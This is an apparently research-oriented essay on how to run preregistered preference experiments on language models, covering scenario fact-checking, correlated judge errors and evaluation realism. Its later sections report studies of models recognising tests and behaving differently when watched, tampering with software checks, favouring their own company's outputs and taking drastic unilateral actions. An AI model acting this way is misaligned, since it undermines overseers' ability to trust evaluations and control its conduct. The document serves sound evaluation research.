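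The protocol needs a precise eligibility rule, or the researcher could reject an unhelpful model as unsuitable and wait for the next one. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families and setting measurable conditions, such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, so that an outsider could tell whether a new release qualifies. The registration should also specify what happens if a company launches a new family, and how many unusable answers would lead the researcher to abandon a model. In their own test, Thomas and colleagues set that limit at half.

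### Testing the protocol on effects that do not exist

To count false results, Thomas and colleagues used two tasks that they knew had no real effect to find. In one, models classified 100 scientific peer reviews as written by a person or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before the public had AI tools that could write them, so the true share of AI reviews was zero. In the other, models read food diaries for 100 pairs of consecutive days and judged on which day the person ate fewer calories. An imaginary dishonest researcher wants to show that people ate less on the second day, as if a diet programme had started in between. There was no such programme, and the second day was lower in 49 of the 100 pairs.

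They tried 11 configurations, including a plain prompt, prompts that hinted at the wanted answer, prompts with worked examples, different randomness settings, and batches of ten items at a time. They ran these on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A configuration counted as a hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. They then checked whether each hack also worked on the next model released. If H(m, c) is 1 when configuration c produces a hack on model m, and 0 when it does not, then

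mitigation rate = #{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1 and H(next(m, c), c) = 0} / #{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1 and next(m, c) exists}

where # means "the number of" and next(m, c) is the next released model that gave usable answers under that configuration. The rate is the share of hacks that the protocol would have stopped. It was 17 of 23 for the reviews, or 73.9%, and 32 of 44 for the diaries, or 72.7%.

In the full grid of results printed in the paper, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (about 24%) reached the 53% bar in the diary task. A configuration picked at random would therefore have failed about 76% of the time, much the same as one picked because it had worked on the previous model. Tuning to the old model gained the dishonest researcher almost nothing on the new one, which is what the protocol is meant to achieve. But the protocol only reduces her chance of a false result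 to that of an untuned configuration, which was still about one in four in this task.

The low threshold explains much of that figure. With 100 pairs and no bias, chance alone would produce 53% or more about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues calculate that a conventional one-sided test at the 5% level requires 59%, which only two of the 184 combinations reached. They chose the lower threshold to detect small shifts, but most of their diary "hacks" would not have produced a significant result to publish.

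In the reviews, hacks carried over between models more often than their overall rate would suggest. About 12% of usable combinations (23 of 197) were hacks, but a hack on one model worked on the next 26% of the time. Four of the six hacks that carried over came from configurations that gave the model ten reviews at once. A weakness that several models share can therefore survive the protocol.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own procedure, which they registered on 25 March 2026, when 14 of the 20 models were out. The first qualifying release was xAI's Grok 4.20, six days later. Seven configurations had produced hacks on GPT 5.4, the last model before the registration, and six of them failed on Grok. This agrees with the earlier results but adds little to them, because the seven comparisons are far from independent. All of them involve the same two models, and six of the comparisons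 use the same 100 diary pairs.

They then considered a more strategic researcher. If she registers the configuration with the largest false effect on the latest model, or the one that has worked on the most models so far, the protocol still stops at least 60% of the hacks. If she uses only one company's models, which may resemble one another more closely, it stops at least half, though on few cases. She could also register many configurations privately and reveal only the one that works. Registries make this harder, since AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions and OSF makes registrations public after a fixed private period, called an embargo. Waiting for a newer model without committing to a plan would give less protection, because four of the six models released after the registration still allowed at least one hack.

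Thomas and colleagues used the diaries to test whether the safeguard also blocks true effects. They resampled the pairs so that the second day really was lower in a chosen share of them, from 55% to 95%. When one model detected the effect, they compared how often the next model also detected it with how often the same model did when tested again. The two rates were similar at every effect size, so changing models did not detectably reduce power. The delay is also modest. Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of about ten days for the next qualifying model.

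### When the model is the subject

In the diary task, the models were measuring instruments, so whether the second day had fewer calories did not depend on which model did the reading. In a preference experiment, the effect is a property of the model itself. If the two-task researcher finds that her model favours the task that helps more people, and the next model shows no such shift, her first result may have come from specification search, or the two models may differ.

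Real differences between models are common enough to make this a serious problem. In Fukushima's study, groups built on Llama 3.1 8B drifted towards agreeing with claims, whether true or false. Groups built on Qwen3 8B, a model of the same size, didn't. If Fukushima had registered the finding from Llama and then tested it on Qwen, the test would have failed to confirm it, even though the effect in Llama was strong and reversed when Fukushima reversed the wording of the claims.

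The protocol therefore suits a general claim better than a claim about one model. The researcher could predict that D will be at least 0.05 in the next general-purpose model from any of four named companies, and she can test this without having seen the data. A single new model would still be weak evidence about models in general, so she would do better to register a test of the next three or four and a rule for combining their results. The power test does not help here, because Thomas and colleagues put the effect in the diaries, where every model could detect it.

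A researcher who cares about one particular model, perhaps because a company is about to deploy it, needs new scenarios rather than a new model. She can develop her prompts on one set of scenarios, freeze everything, and then have somebody else write the scenarios for the confirmatory run. A wording that succeeded only because of quirks in the first set would probably fail on the second. But new scenarios cannot expose a wording that pushes the model towards B for some reason unrelated to helping people, since it would do so in any scenario. To detect that, she needs a comparison, such as an added sentence that recommends B because it is popular.

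She can also use the protocol for part of her experiment. If a second model reads the free-text answers and records the choices, that model is an instrument, so she can replace it with a newly released one without changing the question. This would protect her against having picked a second model because it counted vague answers most favourably, but not against having tuned the scenarios to the model under study.

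### Scenarios that end up in training data

A fully public registration makes the plan easy to check, but it also puts the scenarios online, where companies collect text to train new models. A later model might then recognise the newsletter and the bus timetable, or repeat the published result, instead of choosing as it otherwise would. Ten days between registration and release leaves little time for this, but the risk is greater for anyone who reruns the experiment on models trained a year later.

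Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, dealt with a similar risk by controlling the order of events. They tested whether GPT-5.4 could predict what people prefer, so they told it to answer as an American adult. People and the model chose between the same pairs of life stories, which varied in income, length of life, hardship at work and other details. A research assistant had written the stories by early November 2022, before language models were in wide use. The team collected the model's choices before publishing the results of the human survey, so the model could not have learned them from the publication. The paper's appendix shows a sample pair of stories that was not part of the experiment, which kept the real ones out of public view for longer.

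The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did, with a correlation of 0.33, or 0.36 when the model reasoned first, compared with 0.22 between two people. This was partly because the model was more consistent. When the same pair came up again, the model's two answers correlated at 0.83 or higher, compared with 0.49 for people's. Allowing for this, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model identified the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs, with standard errors of about 12 percentage points. Because the survey results were held back, the model can't have been repeating published answers. The team hypothesizes that it learned from the vast amount of other writing in its training data about which lives people admire.

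A reader can check some of this timing without relying on the team. The model was a fixed snapshot dated 5 March 2026, so it cannot have trained on anything that appeared later. The two-task researcher can likewise make sure the model hasn't trained on her published scenarios by running a dated snapshot before she publishes them.

A researcher can prove that her scenarios existed at registration without showing them to anyone. If she posts only the SHA-256 hash of the scenario file in a public registration, no model can learn the scenarios from it, and when she releases the file later, readers can check that it matches. She should add a long random string to the file before hashing it, because anyone could guess a short text such as "D will be positive", hash the guess and compare. The eligibility rule for future models doesn't need to be hidden, so she can publish it in full and let readers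 see which release she must use.

A researcher who posts only a hash of her prediction file can choose never to release the file. She could post the hashes of two opposite predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. A registry embargo is better in this respect, because the registry holds the full text, keeps it private for a set time and then publishes it whether or not the prediction succeeded.

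Neither method hides the scenarios from the company whose model the researcher tests. The company receives them with every query, so she should check whether its terms allow it to train on them. Once the embargo ends, any developer can also train new models on them. If she plans to repeat the experiment on later models, she can write extra scenarios, register a hash of them and leave them unpublished until she uses them.

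## How are scenarios checked for factual errors?

A scenario file can match its hash and still contain mistakes. The model may then respond to a mistake, and the researcher will record that response as a preference.

### One scenario with four faults

Suppose the two-task researcher drafts this scenario:

> Plain version: Choose one task. A: Proofread the attached 40-page club newsletter. B: Shorten a 60-word leaflet reminding people with flu to ask their doctor for antibiotics.
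>
> Version with the sentence: Choose one task. A: Proofread the attached 40-page club newsletter. B: Shorten a 60-word leaflet reminding people with flu to ask their doctor for antibiotics. The leaflet has to be ready today. B will help more people than A.

The leaflet's premise is false, because a virus causes flu and antibiotics don't work against viruses. A model that can identify the error has reason to disbelieve the sentence about helping more people, and may avoid B in both versions because the advice is bad. The researcher would then see no change and conclude that helping people doesn't affect the model's choice.

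Task A is impossible because no file is attached. A model that notices this may pick B even if it would otherwise prefer A. Or it may ask for the file, which her parsing rule counts as not choosing B.

Even if she corrected the medical advice and attached the newsletter, B would still be quicker, easier and more useful than A. A model that already picks B in all ten plain runs can't pick it more often when she adds the sentence, so the change is zero however much the model favours helping people. If 50 of her 200 scenarios had this fault and the true effect in the others was 0.08, D would be only 0.06.

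The deadline is an unintended difference between the two versions. A fault in both versions may partly cancel out of D, but a fault in only one affects D directly. If 20 of the 200 scenarios had a similar slip, and each slip raised the rate of choosing B in its scenario by 0.5, D would rise by 0.05, which equals her threshold for success.

Her repaired scenario reads:

The plain version reads, "Choose one task. A: Shorten the first leaflet below, which is about storing medicines safely. B: Shorten the second leaflet below, which is about resting and drinking enough when you have flu." The version with the sentence adds "B will help more people than A." at the end.

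Both versions include the full text of both leaflets, which are 150 words each. The tasks now take a similar amount of work, and either leaflet could plausibly help more people, so the added sentence is consistent with the model's knowledge. Whether the model would treat the situation as real is a separate question. But the repair replaced Task A and added two new texts, so she has to check the scenario again.

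### Faults in two well-known tests

Careful authors make such mistakes more often than one might expect. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. In May 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch released a corrected set on 12 June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original set. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the errors were small but critical, and correcting them raised scores generally but left the ranking of models much the same. The old version was therefore a fair guide to which models were better at mathematics, but it understated how good they all were.

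SWE-bench Pro tests whether models can add features to real software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended it as a replacement for an older test. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents examined these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the full set). Software engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks the filter passed, so both counts leave out any faults it missed. One person's audit of the full set, described in the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken" because it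 excludes tasks whose tests accept an incomplete solution.

Weak tests inflate scores, while vague instructions and overly strict tests lower them. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

Both tests have right answers, so a strong model's failure on an easy-looking item suggests that the item is faulty. In a preference experiment, "A" and "B" are both acceptable answers, so data from a faulty scenario look like any other data.

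### Adversarial fact-checking

The researcher therefore has to find the faults by reading the scenarios. In adversarial fact-checking, a validator (a person or model other than the scenario's author) tries to show that the scenario is wrong:

1. The researcher lists every claim in the scenario that could be false, including what it takes for granted, such as that a file is attached or that antibiotics help against flu.
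2. The validator tries to refute each claim from sources.
3. The validator records a verdict of supported, refuted or unverifiable, with the deciding passage and the date.
4. The researcher repairs the scenario or drops it.
5. The validator checks the repaired scenario from the beginning.
6. The researcher freezes the whole set before the confirmatory run.

The second step depends heavily on its sources. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had six models check 1,738 claims taken from chatbots' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. They scored the models from 0 to 1, weighting the three kinds of verdict equally, and random guessing would score about 0.31. Working from memory, GPT-5.1 scored 0.55 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.60. Given the passage that human checkers had relied on, they scored 0.77 and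 0.75. When they had to find that passage among up to ten web pages, they scored about 0.70. Newer models may do better, but these scores are too low for a researcher to accept a single model's verdict as final.

The text around a claim can also mislead a validator. When Niwa and colleagues gave the models the full answer that a claim came from, all four small open models did much worse. One went from marking 54% of claims as supported to marking 93%, even though it was told to judge only the claim. The two commercial models' results changed little. Researchers using a small model should send it each claim alone, reworded to make sense without the scenario.

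She should also limit how much she sends at once. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model found planted errors reasonably well in batches of one to ten documents, but its detection rate fell sharply at 48. The model had to fetch the documents from the web, so it may have failed to open some of them rather than lost track of them.

The third verdict is for claims that no source confirms or refutes. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports an audit of 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles written by a language model. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims confirmed as true fell from 94% to 56%, but the share shown to be false stayed below 2%. Most of the rest were unverifiable, so a validator limited to "true" and "false" would have had to guess. Researchers can usually replace an unverifiable claim in a scenario with one that a source covers, or with an openly invented detail, such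 as the name of a club.

The validator records the passage so that someone can open it and read it. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into a table of facts drawn from published studies and asked a model to check it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and missed two pairs of swapped columns and rows. It also cited page numbers to support the misplaced entries. The date of the check matters too, because facts change. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time.

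Repairs add new text, so they need checking, especially if a model writes them. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a public leaderboard on which the newest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising a document they were given.

Sources don't help the validator find faults within the scenario itself, such as a missing attachment or a deadline in only one version, and may even distract from them. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) gave three small models 300 self-contradictory claims. By majority vote, the models accepted about 1% of the claims when given no source and 14% when given one. The researcher can find unintended differences more reliably with a program that lists every word that differs between the two versions. For missing attachments and options that are better in every respect, the validator needs separate questions, such as "Can someone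 complete each task with what is provided?" and "Is there any reason to choose A?"

### What validators should not see

A validator who knows that the researcher hopes for a shift towards B may, even unintentionally, look harder for faults in scenarios that seem likely to shift the other way. Even if every fault found is real, the remaining scenarios would favour the prediction. Validators therefore shouldn't know the hypothesis. This is easier to arrange if one validator checks the facts in the plain version and a program compares the versions.

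Showing validators the model responses is even worse, because they can then see which way each scenario went. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers formed their own judgement from the task, its tests and a reference solution before they looked at the AI analysis or the models' attempts. The automated filter did read those attempts, which is reasonable for a coding test because a correct solution that fails is evidence of a bad test. In a preference experiment, a validator who reads the responses mainly learns which scenarios produced inconvenient results.

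Suppose the sentence about helping people has no effect, and the changes in the 200 scenarios are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.27. Suppose also that 40% of the scenarios have a real fault, close to the rate in FrontierMath, and that the faults are unrelated to the direction of the change. The researcher, disappointed, rereads only the 100 or so scenarios that moved towards A, finds faults in 40 and drops them. D rises from zero to about 0.054, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.10, and by her own decision rule the result now supports her prediction. If she had reread all 200, she would have dropped about 40 that moved in each direction, and D would have stayed near zero.

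This is specification search, even though she could defend every exclusion. If she notices a fault after the run, she should keep the frozen set for the main result. She can then ask a validator who has seen no responses to recheck all 200 scenarios, and report a second analysis, labelled exploratory, without the faulty ones.

### Measuring a validator with planted errors

When a validator reports no faults, the scenarios may have none, or the validator may have missed them all. To test the validator, the researcher can take 40 spare scenarios that people have already checked thoroughly, plant one error in each of 20, shuffle all 40, and see what it reports. Using spare scenarios keeps the planted errors out of the frozen set. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) lists types of error for scientific papers, including altered numbers, overstated claims and reversed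 conclusions, which she could adapt. She should add the faults that matter most in her own experiment, such as a stray deadline.

Suppose two validators each miss 4 of the 20 errors, or 20%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same error 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If she finds that both missed the same 3 errors, their joint miss rate is 15%. An overlap of three or more would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time, so the validators probably share a weakness. If 60 of her 200 scenarios were faulty, a joint miss rate of 4% would leave two or three faulty scenarios in the frozen set, and 15% would leave nine.

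Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of how often checkers miss the same error. Three shared misses in 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 38%, while 15 in 100 would narrow the range to about 9% to 24%. Planted errors may also differ from the ones authors make by accident, as *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) notes about its own test. That test planted 100 errors in papers, and every AI review system missed the same seven.

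Zhou and Lin ran the closest published equivalent on short factual claims. For each type of error, three models judged 300 true claims and 300 corrupted ones without sources. All three missed the same 15.9% of altered numbers that a stronger model could detect, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. They all missed the same 3.1% of swapped names, 18 times the expected rate. When given a trusted source for each claim, the models caught every one of these errors and accepted every true claim, but this test was easy because the source directly contradicted the altered word. On a harder set of scientific claims, the number of false claims that all three accepted fell from 10 in 190 to none once they could read the study's abstract, though individual models still made some of the same mistakes.

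### Why a second model adds less than it seems

Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if errors were random. More accurate models shared more of their errors. The paper also found that a model used as a judge tends to overrate weaker models, especially those from its own company. This is a reason not to let the model that wrote the scenarios validate them.

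A standard formula converts a panel of n judges, whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the two validators who shared three misses, ρ is (0.15 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8), or about 0.69, so they are equivalent to about 1.2 independent validators. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

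The problem persists in more recent models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was still slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone, because the small models are often wrong.

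However, a researcher looking for faults can investigate any claim that even one validator rejects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how often a majority vote can discard a correct answer. Fifteen models voting together answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions. A weak validator can therefore be worth including if its mistakes differ from the others' and someone checks its objections.

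None of these studies tested validators on preference scenarios, and most set a task other than finding faults. The researcher's own planted-error test is better evidence about her validators than any of the percentages above.

### False alarms

Acting on every objection can mean changing claims that were true. Suppose the 200 scenarios contain 1,000 checkable claims, of which 30 are false. A validator that catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones will object to 24 false claims and about 48 true ones, so about two in three of its objections are mistaken. Without sources, a validator can wrongly reject far more than 5% of true claims. By majority vote, Zhou and Lin's three models rejected about 42% of the true claims in the set with altered numbers. Poor sources don't solve the problem, as the models wrongly rejected about two-thirds of the true scientific claims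 when a simple keyword search supplied the sources.

Validators sometimes raise false alarms because they apply a stricter standard than the author intended. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), two models reviewed claims that another model had written from tables of statistics. Llama 3.3 rejected claims for any rounding until the researchers changed its instructions, and most of the claims that Qwen3 marked false differed from the table only by rounding. Validators with similar overall scores can err in opposite directions. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found that eight models were statistically indistinguishable at judging whether a source supported a claim, but differed substantially in how often they accepted bad citations and rejected good ones.

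A planted-error test should therefore include clean scenarios, like the 20 unaltered ones here. The researcher also needs people to judge the objections to her real scenarios. *To Err Is Human* (2025) uses both methods. Its team planted 90 errors in 15 papers to see how many an AI checker would catch, and separately had people judge all 316 problems the checker reported in published papers.

If the researcher edits a scenario in response to a false alarm, she may introduce an error. If she drops it, she loses a sound scenario, and if the validator mostly flags scenarios with numbers in them, the remaining set will no longer represent the choices she wanted to study. Someone should check each flagged claim against the source before she changes anything. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three people to check each one from scratch. At that rate, checking all 1,000 claims would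 cost $7,500. Checking only the 72 or so that the validator flagged would cost about $540, but the six errors it missed would remain in the scenarios.

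## How is realism judged, and does it change the result?

A scenario can look like a test even when all its facts are right. The repaired leaflet scenario opens with "Choose one task", which few people write to a chatbot, and one version ends by stating outright that B will help more people. A model that recognises the set-up may pick whatever it predicts a researcher will approve of. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether or not it appears in the model's output. A realism review checks beforehand whether a scenario could pass for a situation the model would meet in ordinary use.

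A scenario can be realistic without being accurate. The first draft of the leaflet scenario relied on the false claim that antibiotics cure flu, but people do believe this, so a real user might well have sent it. Correcting the error made the scenario less like real use. A scenario that seems plausible to a human reader may also seem artificial to a model, because the model may notice regularities that the reader misses, such as files that are too tidy. Models can even mistake real use for a test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate genuine coding sessions, and it sometimes confidently labelled them as tests.

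### Blind comparison with real conversations

Much of the published work uses Petri, a tool in which one model, the auditor, plays the user and the surrounding software while a second model, the target, responds. Anthropic built it and has since handed it to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, as it announced in *Donating open source Petri*. Kissane and colleagues showed a judge model one Petri transcript and one real transcript, without saying which was which, and asked it to rank them by realism. They repeated this with many real transcripts and computed

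realism win rate = (pairs in which the judge ranks the test as more realistic) / (all pairs)

A judge that could not tell the two apart would give a win rate of about 50%. In the main experiment, the target had to fix a software bug. One of the automatic checks was impossible to pass, and the user had asked the target not to alter the checks. When the auditor invented all the materials, the win rate was 4.6%. When it could draw on real standing instructions, tool descriptions and code, the win rate rose to 32.8%, and the judge described the transcript as too clean much less often.

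The rate depends on which real transcripts the judge sees. If they are everyday coding sessions, a judge can often identify the test by picking the more harmful or dramatic transcript. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a comparison set of 30 real sessions, ten of which contain misbehaviour, so that a judge can't identify the test by misbehaviour alone. The researcher in the two-task example would need real messages in which someone gives a model two tasks at once. If those messages were all long, the judge could pick out her short scenarios by length alone.

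The order of presentation also affects the result. In *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile*, Menon had two judges compare ten Petri transcripts with ten real ones in both orders. The judges rated a test as more realistic more often when it came second, by 30 to 43 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 7 to 9 points for Claude Opus 4.5. With the order balanced, Sonnet still judged the test more realistic in 28% to 45% of pairs. Yet when Sonnet scored the transcripts one at a time from 0 to 10, no test had a higher average score than any real conversation. Single ratings have other problems. Kissane and colleagues found that they bunched around a few values and that some real sessions were marked as tests. Researchers who use a model as a judge should therefore balance the order, use both kinds of rating and report any disagreement between them.

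People can also find giveaways. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the team read transcripts and rewrote the instructions that produced them. They added specific names and places, removed wording that implied nobody was watching, and moved the opportunity for bad behaviour to later in the conversation. On Claude models, these edits cut stated evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%. An automatic filter that sent implausible auditor messages back for rewriting cut it by 37.2%, and the two together cut it by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so using both would lower a rate of 20% to about 10.5%.

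The tool's own developers made that revision, and all the win rates above come from model judges. None of these studies tests whether experts in a scenario's subject would agree with the judges. For the leaflets, someone who edits health information could tell the researcher whether such a request ever arises and what it usually looks like, but not whether the model will treat it as real.

### Asking the model afterwards

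A researcher can ask the model whether a conversation came from an evaluation. Needham and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), and Souly, Kirk and colleagues reused their prompts in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). They loaded a finished conversation into the model's context and added the question at the end. They also ran blind pairwise comparisons.

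The simulation imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and the real transcripts came from the researchers' own institute's use of it. To separate the effect of the task from that of the simulated surroundings, the researchers summarised the real tasks and ran them again inside the simulation. In pairwise comparisons, the best model distinguished these reruns from the originals with only 62% accuracy, and most models did worse than chance. But when the simulated task gave models an opportunity to sabotage safety research, they recognised the test far more often, and they frequently cited the high stakes in their explanations.

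Souly and colleagues call the first kind of cue environment-driven and the second task-driven. More realistic surroundings remove only the environment-driven cues. Kissane and colleagues found the same limit in a scenario where a model learns that it will be shut down. Adding real materials left the win rate near zero, while rewriting the premise raised it to 15.0% and doing both raised it to 19.3%. In a preference experiment, the main task-driven cue is the choice itself, since users seldom ask a model which job it would like.

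Asking a model afterwards whether it was being tested can overstate its awareness, because the question may introduce an idea the model had never considered. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, treat a model's ability to spot tests when prompted as closer to an upper bound on its awareness, and its unprompted remarks about being tested as a lower bound.

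### Searching the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can search it for unprompted remarks about being tested. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases with reasoning switched on and 26.5% with it off. For a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, the figures were 17.1% and 12.7%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the team could not see GPT-5's reasoning, so this is only weak evidence that the model did not consider the possibility.

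A model can also mention that a scenario might not be real without believing it. Models often raised the possibility, went on with the task and later reasoned as if everything were real. Mentions can be missed, too. OpenAI found that one of its models had come to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be grading it, and that people had to read extensively to spot such terms.

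The same March 2026 post traces where the remarks came from. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had reported that OpenAI's o3 model remarked that a situation looked like a test of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI then examined a stage of o3's training that came before any safety training and rewarded only capability. Over that stage, the rate of such remarks in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks were alignment tests. In capability tests it stayed at zero. A researcher therefore has to measure the rate on her own scenarios rather than borrow one from another kind of test.

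Researchers can miss a model's awareness of being tested if they count only the last attempt at a scenario. Petri's auditor can rewind a conversation and try again, and it often does so when the target becomes suspicious, so the last attempt looks more natural than the scenario was. Souly and colleagues report the rate of awareness in the last attempt, in any attempt and on average over all attempts. Likewise, if a preference researcher reruns a scenario each time the model mentions a test, the final data will contain no such mentions even though the model recognises the scenario as a test.

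The two-task researcher's registered settings turn reasoning off and count only a bare "A" or "B", so a search for signs of awareness would find nothing even if the model had recognised the test. She could measure awareness in an extra set of runs with reasoning on, but reasoning may also change the choices, so the rate she found might not apply to her main data.

### Probing the model's internal states

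A probe looks for awareness in the numbers a model computes while it reads. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one for each of six open models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues (2025), one member of each pair saying that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At each layer ℓ of the network they averaged the difference between the two internal states and scaled the result to length one, which gave a direction v. The probe score of a new prompt x is

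s(x) = a(x) · v

where a(x) is the model's internal state at the last word fragment of the prompt. Higher scores mean that the prompt looks more like real use.

At the best layer, every model's probe separated real chat messages from honesty-test questions with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen real message as more like real use than a randomly chosen test question, so 0.5 is guessing. However, a judge found no sign that the model was aware of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The probe also did not predict which answers would mention testing, since the rank correlation between probe score and judge score never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value.

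A search for remarks about being tested may miss something the model represents internally. But the honesty questions also differ from ordinary chat in topic and style, and the probe may partly be responding to those differences. Heidari and colleagues did show that the direction has some causal role. Pushing a model's internal states towards the "evaluator" side during generation raised the judge's score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. This changed what models wrote about being tested, but the result doesn't show that it changed their choices. Outsiders also can't use the method on commercial models whose internals are closed to them.

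### Does realism change behaviour?

Most of the evidence so far shows that models can recognise tests. This matters to a preference experiment only if recognising the test changes the model's choices. Several teams made tests more realistic and measured behaviour again, with mixed results.

In Kissane and colleagues' bug-fixing tests, making the tests much more realistic did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the software's checks. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, tampered slightly more, but the margins of error were wide. Even the improved tests lost about two comparisons in three, and Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a situation is real. Misbehaviour also stayed broadly similar for most models in the *Petri 2.0* comparison. Several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but Anthropic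 attributes this to the rewriting, which made the opportunities so subtle that some models missed them.

Ahlqvist and colleagues found larger shifts. A copy of the target model criticised several drafts of each auditor message for realism and picked the most natural one. This raised the win rate from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Concerning behaviour rose in the first three models and fell in GPT-5.5.

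The realistic tests were also longer, more gradual and less blunt, so the results don't establish that three of the models had behaved better earlier because they suspected a test. GPT-5.5's worst scores had come largely from drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found documented wrongdoing and had nobody to turn to. The realistic versions no longer put it in that position. Sonnet 4.6 had refused openly harmful requests but went along with harm hidden in routine work. Either change could have happened without any change in the model's awareness of being tested.

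A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of a model's awareness of being tested has to vary what the model believes while keeping the scenario the same. OpenAI says its work with Apollo found that o3's remarks about testing had a causal effect on its rate of misaligned actions. But in one of the tests OpenAI followed most closely, that rate hardly changed during the training stage in which o3 increasingly reasoned about graders and oversight.

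### Evidence on preferences in particular

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a preference experiment. It asked models to estimate neutral quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user would donate to a good cause if the answer fell above a threshold, or in other runs below it. Most models' estimates leaned towards the side that triggered the donation. In another test, programming assistants marked answers that all came from one model but were labelled with different models' names. Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled as an Anthropic model's than to those labelled as OpenAI's, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. An instruction to mark fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. A model that suspects a test might correct itself as Claude Code did,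 but an explicit instruction may not have the same effect as a suspicion the model forms by itself.

In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) examined evaluation awareness directly, but their evidence is weak. Bloom is Anthropic's tool for generating many scenarios about one behaviour, in this case a model's tendency to favour options linked to itself. A judge scored 150 runs with Sonnet 4.5 for unrealism, invalidity and evaluation awareness. Removing the runs that scored 7 or more out of 10 slightly raised the measured self-preference. The increase could mean that models hide the bias when they suspect a test, or that some bad scenarios produced both suspicion and no bias.

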